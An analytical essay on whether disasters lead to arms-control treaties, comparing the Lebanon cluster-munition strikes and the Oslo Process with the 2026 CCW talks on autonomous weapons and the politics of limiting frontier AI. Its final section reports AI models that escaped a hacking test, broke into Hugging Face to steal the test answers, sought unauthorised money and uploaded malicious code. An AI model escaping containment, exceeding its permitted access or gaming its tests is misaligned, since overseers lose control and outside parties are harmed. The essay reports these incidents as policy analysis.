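In 2024, according to Castellanos-Jankiewicz, a swarm of ten autonomous drones struck a field near Bakhmut in eastern Ukraine and killed at least two soldiers, probably the first people to die in such an attack. Their deaths may have had little effect. The Ukrainian drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy said that AI had identified the targets, and said of the chosen area, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead."

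In July 2026 a Russian drone killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia. Its operators had programmed it to destroy propane tanks at a petrol station, but it failed to clear a building and exploded near people sheltering there. Investigators found that it had flown without a link to an operator and steered itself with a commercially available Nvidia chip. Castellanos-Jankiewicz observes that the operators "selected a target category, not a victim".

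Both attacks appear to have used weapons that fit the definition of an autonomous weapon, though the details come from an opinion piece that draws on press reports. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports more cautiously that, according to activists, drones able to strike targets independently have already been used in a few instances. It says they have not been widely deployed.

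Neither attack had nearly as much diplomatic effect as the strikes in Lebanon. Docherty had counted 91 countries in favour of a binding treaty in May 2023. In November 2026, midway through the CCW's review conference, the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots put the number at 98 in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Support does not appear to have surged, though the two counts may use different criteria. After the Lebanon war, by comparison, open support for a binding agreement on cluster munitions grew from six states to 46 in about five months.

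Scale is one likely reason. The two attacks killed at least five people in a war in which drones with human pilots kill people every day. In Lebanon the duds went on injuring returning families for months, and deminers could photograph the duds where they lay. The cause was also much easier to establish in Lebanon, because an unexploded M-85 is recognisable, whereas the wreck of a drone may not show who or what chose its target. Castellanos-Jankiewicz writes that when jamming has cut the link to a drone, nobody can verify what it detected, even afterwards. The Bakhmut attack was also politically difficult, because Ukraine carried it out while defending itself against an invasion, and many of the governments that favour a treaty support Ukraine.

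The deaths may still have made a difference. Most states already wanted a treaty, so the number in favor could not rise much. The CCW's conference in November 2006 also produced a weak result, only months after the strikes in Lebanon. The change in opinion became visible because Norway offered governments another place to negotiate, and nobody made a similar offer in 2026.

### Geneva, November 2026

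For most of the preceding year, the states that wanted a treaty had been trying to get one through the CCW. In September 2025, Brazil declared on behalf of 42 countries that they were ready to negotiate "within the CCW" on the basis of a draft that an expert group had been revising. By September 2026, more than 70 states supported that work as a basis for negotiations, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

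*Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (Løvold, 2026) reports that in October Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama formally proposed 25 days of negotiations on a new CCW protocol, with a draft due in 2027. Four of the seven had belonged to the core group that ran the Oslo Process. An ambassador from Peru, a fifth member of that group, then drafted a compromise with 30 days of talks and a 2028 deadline. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) adds that 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on the subject on 29 October. The core group had taken the cluster munitions talks out of the CCW, but these five members were now using their Oslo experience within it.

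The review conference opened on 16 November, and Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold 2026) gives the fullest account of what followed. Løvold writes for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, but the main facts agree with the news agencies' reports. A clear majority backed the plan for a binding protocol by 2028, but by Thursday evening objectors had put all its operative parts in square brackets, which the UN uses to mark disputed text. The organisers of the Oslo Process had deliberately avoided this practice by writing a single draft themselves and revising it after each conference.

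On Friday night the majority gradually gave way, hoping to win over Russia and the United States. The "protocol" became "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements". At about two in the morning the text still contained "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", but Russia reportedly objected to both, and by half past three they had been removed.

The members finally agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" on lethal autonomous weapons over the next two years. They did not decide whether it would be legally binding or prohibit anything, and any member can still block the result. *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (The New Indian Express, 2026) reports that the conference president, Julien Thöni, told AFP the work should establish which weapons the law of war forbids and which ones states may regulate.

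*Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reports that the Swiss foreign ministry called the mandate a significant step forward. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called it a "significant achievement". The mandate did go further than earlier ones, which had only asked experts to formulate elements of a possible instrument. But there is no agreement on the instrument's legal force or content, so it could turn out to be another set of voluntary principles, which the United States and Britain have long preferred.

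Campaigners were disappointed, but most did not publicly call for a walkout. Stop Killer Robots complained of a "watered-down mandate", and Verity Coyle of Human Rights Watch said the outcome lacked the urgency the technology required. The news agencies did not report either of them calling for an outside process, although Human Rights Watch had proposed one four years earlier. Løvold did call for one, writing that states serious about protecting people from AI weapons would now have to pursue that protection "elsewhere".

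No government in these accounts offered to host such talks, whereas Støre had offered before the 2006 conference ended. The 2006 outcome was easier to abandon because it promised only one more meeting of experts. A government that leaves now would have to explain why it is giving up on an instrument it has just agreed to help write, and the talks are not due to finish until 2028.

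## Whether a similar event could bring limits on dangerous AI

Docherty's case for an autonomous weapons treaty does not depend on another disaster, but many people who want limits on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, think their own case does. The dangers they fear most, such as a system that escapes human control or helps someone make a biological weapon, have not yet caused mass deaths. They argue that governments are unlikely to restrict a profitable and strategically valuable industry because of a forecast, and will act only after a concrete event makes the forecast believable.

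Some historical evidence supports the idea that a crisis could bring limits on dangerous AI. Chesterman (2026), in *Architecture Without an Architect?*, writes that major change in global institutions "requires crisis", and points out that the League of Nations and the United Nations each followed a world war. In a book excerpt reprinted in AI Safety Fundamentals' *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements*, Paul Scharre similarly writes that states often don't understand how terrible a weapon is until they see it on the battlefield. But starting from institutions that exist and looking back for the crisis behind each one leaves out the crises that produced nothing.

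In the political scientist John Kingdon's account, a crisis changes policy only when officials recognise a problem, someone has a workable solution ready, and the politics favour action, perhaps because the public mood has shifted or a new government has taken office. Kingdon called the short period when all three coincide a "policy window", and the people who use it to push a prepared proposal "policy entrepreneurs". A disaster mainly supplies the first condition. The cluster treaty fits this account well. Clark's slides made the problem hard to ignore, but Norway already had its pledge and its project team before the war, and Kongstad and Østern acted as policy entrepreneurs.

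People who apply this reasoning to AI usually cite nuclear accidents or the ozone hole. They rarely mention Lebanon, which makes it a useful test because nobody picked it to fit the argument.

### Lebanon and the five conditions

Past disasters suggest that five conditions make an international agreement more likely: an existing institution that can convene states and draft a text, clear attribution, harm that crosses borders, political alignment among key governments, and an available solution.

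The Chernobyl reactor accident of April 1986 met all five conditions. Fallout spread across Europe, and workers at a Swedish power station detected it two days after the explosion. The Soviet Union already belonged to the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose staff could draft treaties, and governments concluded two conventions within five months. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979 did almost no harm outside the plant and led to no treaty. When scientists reported the ozone hole in 1985, UN officials had already spent years preparing an agreement, and the chemical company DuPont had substitutes to sell. Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol in 1987.

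The response to Chernobyl is a weaker precedent for limits on AI than its speed suggests. The two conventions adopted after the accident required governments to report nuclear accidents and help one another afterwards, but did not restrict reactors. The Montreal Protocol restricted the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, but it took more than a decade of groundwork.

The Lebanon strikes clearly met the attribution condition, since Israel did not deny firing the submunitions. Solutions were also available: a full ban like Belgium's, or a 1 percent limit on failure rates, which the war later discredited.

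A few members could block a ban in the existing institution, the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). The CCW was still useful as a meeting place, since Clark found his audience there, but states negotiated the treaty in a new forum.

Nearly all the people injured by duds were in Lebanon, although Hezbollah also fired a few cluster rockets into Israel. Other governments had reason to care because they owned the same kind of weapon and could see in southern Lebanon what their own shells would do. Human Rights Watch counted at least 76 countries with stockpiles, and Norway's own depots held the M-85.

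Political alignment existed only among the governments that chose to come to Oslo, and three major powers, the United States, Russia and China, stayed out.

Lebanon therefore met two of the conditions and largely failed the other three, yet a treaty followed. A blocked institution, local harm and opposition from major powers did not prevent it, but they affected what kind of treaty it was. Only willing countries joined the cluster treaty, whereas every country eventually joined the Montreal Protocol. One case cannot establish a general rule, but it shows that a shock can lead to a treaty without all five conditions. Whether a treaty joined only by willing countries would be enough depends on the danger.

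### Why AI is a harder case

The cluster strikes in Lebanon showed governments a familiar harm from an old weapon. In *Make cluster bombs illegal*, Nash (2006), who coordinated the Cluster Munition Coalition, called the evidence from the war "the latest example" of a pattern documented over 40 years. His case did not require anyone to believe in a new kind of danger. Human Rights Watch warned that the problem could grow exponentially, but it was extrapolating from weapons already in depots. Officials who witness an AI warning shot would have to infer a much larger harm from it, and they may not have long to do so. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) summarises a warning from the UN's scientific panel on AI that clear evidence may come too late to act on.

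Some advocates of an immediate halt to frontier development doubt that any warning shot would produce an adequate response. They argue that the event would have to come early enough, be sudden, shocking and unexpected, be traceable to AI, and turn people against further development. Most of the likely candidates would not meet all these conditions. If AI helped someone cause a pandemic, investigators might never prove AI's role, and the public would want AI to help find a cure. Armed robots have appeared gradually in Ukraine, and an army that loses machines instead of soldiers wants more machines. A cyberattack on power or water supplies would probably lead to more spending on AI for defence.

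The Lebanon case fits these criteria well. The duds surprised even the UN's clearance staff in Tyre, and nobody proposed more cluster munitions as the remedy.

A bigger difficulty is that limits on frontier AI may not work unless every capable developer joins. A ban on cluster munitions protects civilians roughly in proportion to its membership, because a shell that Norway has destroyed cannot hurt anyone, whatever Russia does. But if the danger from AI is a system that nobody can control, a single developer outside the agreement could bring it about for everyone. According to the UN panel's figures, which Tanner and colleagues cite, the United States has about 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15 percent. A coalition of all other countries would cover only about 10 percent. Most of its members would also have no frontier models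 to give up, whereas Norway and Britain could start by destroying their own cluster munitions.

A warning shot might not slow the leaders either. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models their race as a choice between leading and following, in which the runner-up gets almost nothing. A disaster would do the same amount of harm, D, to both sides, whoever caused it. A warning shot may convince them that D is larger than they thought, but this lowers the value of leading and following equally, so their incentive to finish first is unchanged. If each side also trusts its own system more than its rival's, the warning shot speeds up the race. The paper allows an exception for an event severe enough to bring in outside liability rules.

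The algebra is correct, but it compares only leading with following. A larger D also makes it more attractive for neither side to build the system. An agreement would aim for that outcome, though each side would still need to trust the other to stop. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the incentive to sign may depend sensitively on how far the leading state is ahead. It also assumes that the signatories already fear AI as governments feared nuclear war in the 1960s. A warning shot would have to create that fear, and it is uncertain whether one would.

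A coalition without the leading developers could still be useful. The legal scholar Matthijs Maas argues, in a book reviewed in Chesterman's essay, that small, like-minded groups can settle norms that later become the basis for wider cooperation. The coalition could also draft a text for governments to start from after a worse event. Some members might have more leverage over outsiders than the Oslo states had over Russia. The Netherlands, for example, is home to ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips.

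Chesterman objects that norms of this kind take time, which the world may not have. The coalition would also need a simple rule to defend. Scharre finds that complete bans on a weapon have tended to work better than detailed rules about its use, because everyone can see when someone breaks a ban. AI has no agreed equivalent. MLex's *Global 'red lines' on AI essential, say industry leaders, politicians, laureates* (2025) reports that more than 200 prominent figures called in September 2025 for an international agreement on red lines by the end of 2026. With a few weeks left, governments have not concluded one.

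### The break-ins of 2026

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Arnold and Llerena's *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026) recounts that five days later OpenAI revealed its models were responsible. OpenAI had been testing the hacking ability of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, with their usual refusals reduced. The models escaped the test environment, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test. Many articles called the incident a warning shot, including Fortune's *OpenAI’s rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026).

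Anthropic then reviewed its own tests and at first found three similar cases. One of its models had tried to access money without permission and uploaded malicious code to a software repository, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*. Meta confirmed another case in early August. Xinhua's *Why U.S. AI models keep "breaking out"* (2026) adds that Britain's AI Security Institute tested seven models and recorded 19 actions that clearly went beyond the limits of the tests, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. The institute found no evidence of real-world harm.

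Worse incidents had attracted less attention. *What Makes a Warning Shot?* describes how an attacker used Claude and ChatGPT to break into nine Mexican government agencies between December 2025 and February 2026 and steal hundreds of millions of records, which drew little political reaction. It suggests the July incidents had more effect partly because the companies themselves announced them and stressed their importance. Clark's presentation in Geneva had a similar effect.

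This dependence on the companies makes attribution less secure than it was in Lebanon. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, quotes an OpenAI employee who told *Time* that related incidents had been happening internally "for a while". A company can keep quiet about incidents inside its own systems in a way that would have been impossible with the duds in Tebnine. Some experts also questioned what the disclosures meant. One told Xinhua that OpenAI's warning about its model's hacking skills "conveniently serves as an ad for it".

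The companies began to reconsider how they ran such tests, according to Claims Journal's *AI Firms Debate Putting Cyber Tests Online After Model Hacks* (2026). By September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was calling on developers to slow down until safety work and independent oversight could catch up. *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed the idea but did not help work out the details.

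In Washington, the leaders of a House cybersecurity subcommittee asked OpenAI for a briefing, and fifteen Republican state attorneys general demanded that it preserve its records. The Washington Examiner's *Fears rise about models breaking containment following OpenAI hack into Hugging Face* (2026) reports that a Democratic congressman called for mandatory testing and international cooperation. But the framework the White House completed in early August was voluntary, according to Stanciuc's *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (2026). President Trump had ordered a voluntary framework on 2 June, before the break-ins became public. As Kingdon's account would predict, when the window opened, the government used the solution it already had.

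Støre, now Norway's prime minister, again led the international response. On 21 September he and Finland's president launched an appeal for control of frontier AI (Aas and Revheim-Rafaelsen, *Støre med internasjonalt KI-initiativ*, 2026). The appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), refers to AI systems "circumventing testing safeguards". *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that leaders and ministers from 21 countries and the European Commission signed it. They asked for mandatory testing before release, and for UN members to consider a new body that would set standards and verify compliance. The United States, China, Britain, Japan and India did not sign.

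Støre had moved about as fast as in 2006, but his 2006 announcement had led straight to negotiations on a ban, and the 2026 appeal did not. Its supporters also did not clearly want to restrict development itself. Singapore signed, but five days later its foreign minister told the UN that it was "too late to call for a halt", as Garekar reports in *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety* (2026). The minister suggested exploring a framework convention on safeguards instead.

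The United States and China made a narrower arrangement. At a Washington summit that ended in late September, they agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI in November. Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs. The channel resembles what governments agreed to after Chernobyl, but it is not a treaty. On 9 November, governments and AI companies pledged in Paris to test for dangerous capabilities and share warnings of serious incidents, according to Teige (2026), in *Finland’s AI Safety Push*. Later that month, Trump and Xi agreed that humans must stay involved in major military decisions made by AI, but Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, reports that neither side explained how this would work.

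By early December 2026 the break-ins had led to several promises but no binding international limits on frontier AI. It is still early, since the Oslo declaration came six months after the ceasefire in Lebanon and OpenAI's disclosure is less than five months old. The harm was also slight, and in the best-known case an American model attacked an American company, as Sherman (2026) points out in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*. The lack of a treaty is therefore weak evidence about how governments would respond to an event that killed people. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Andrea Miotti (2026) urges them to ban superintelligence now, without waiting for such an event.
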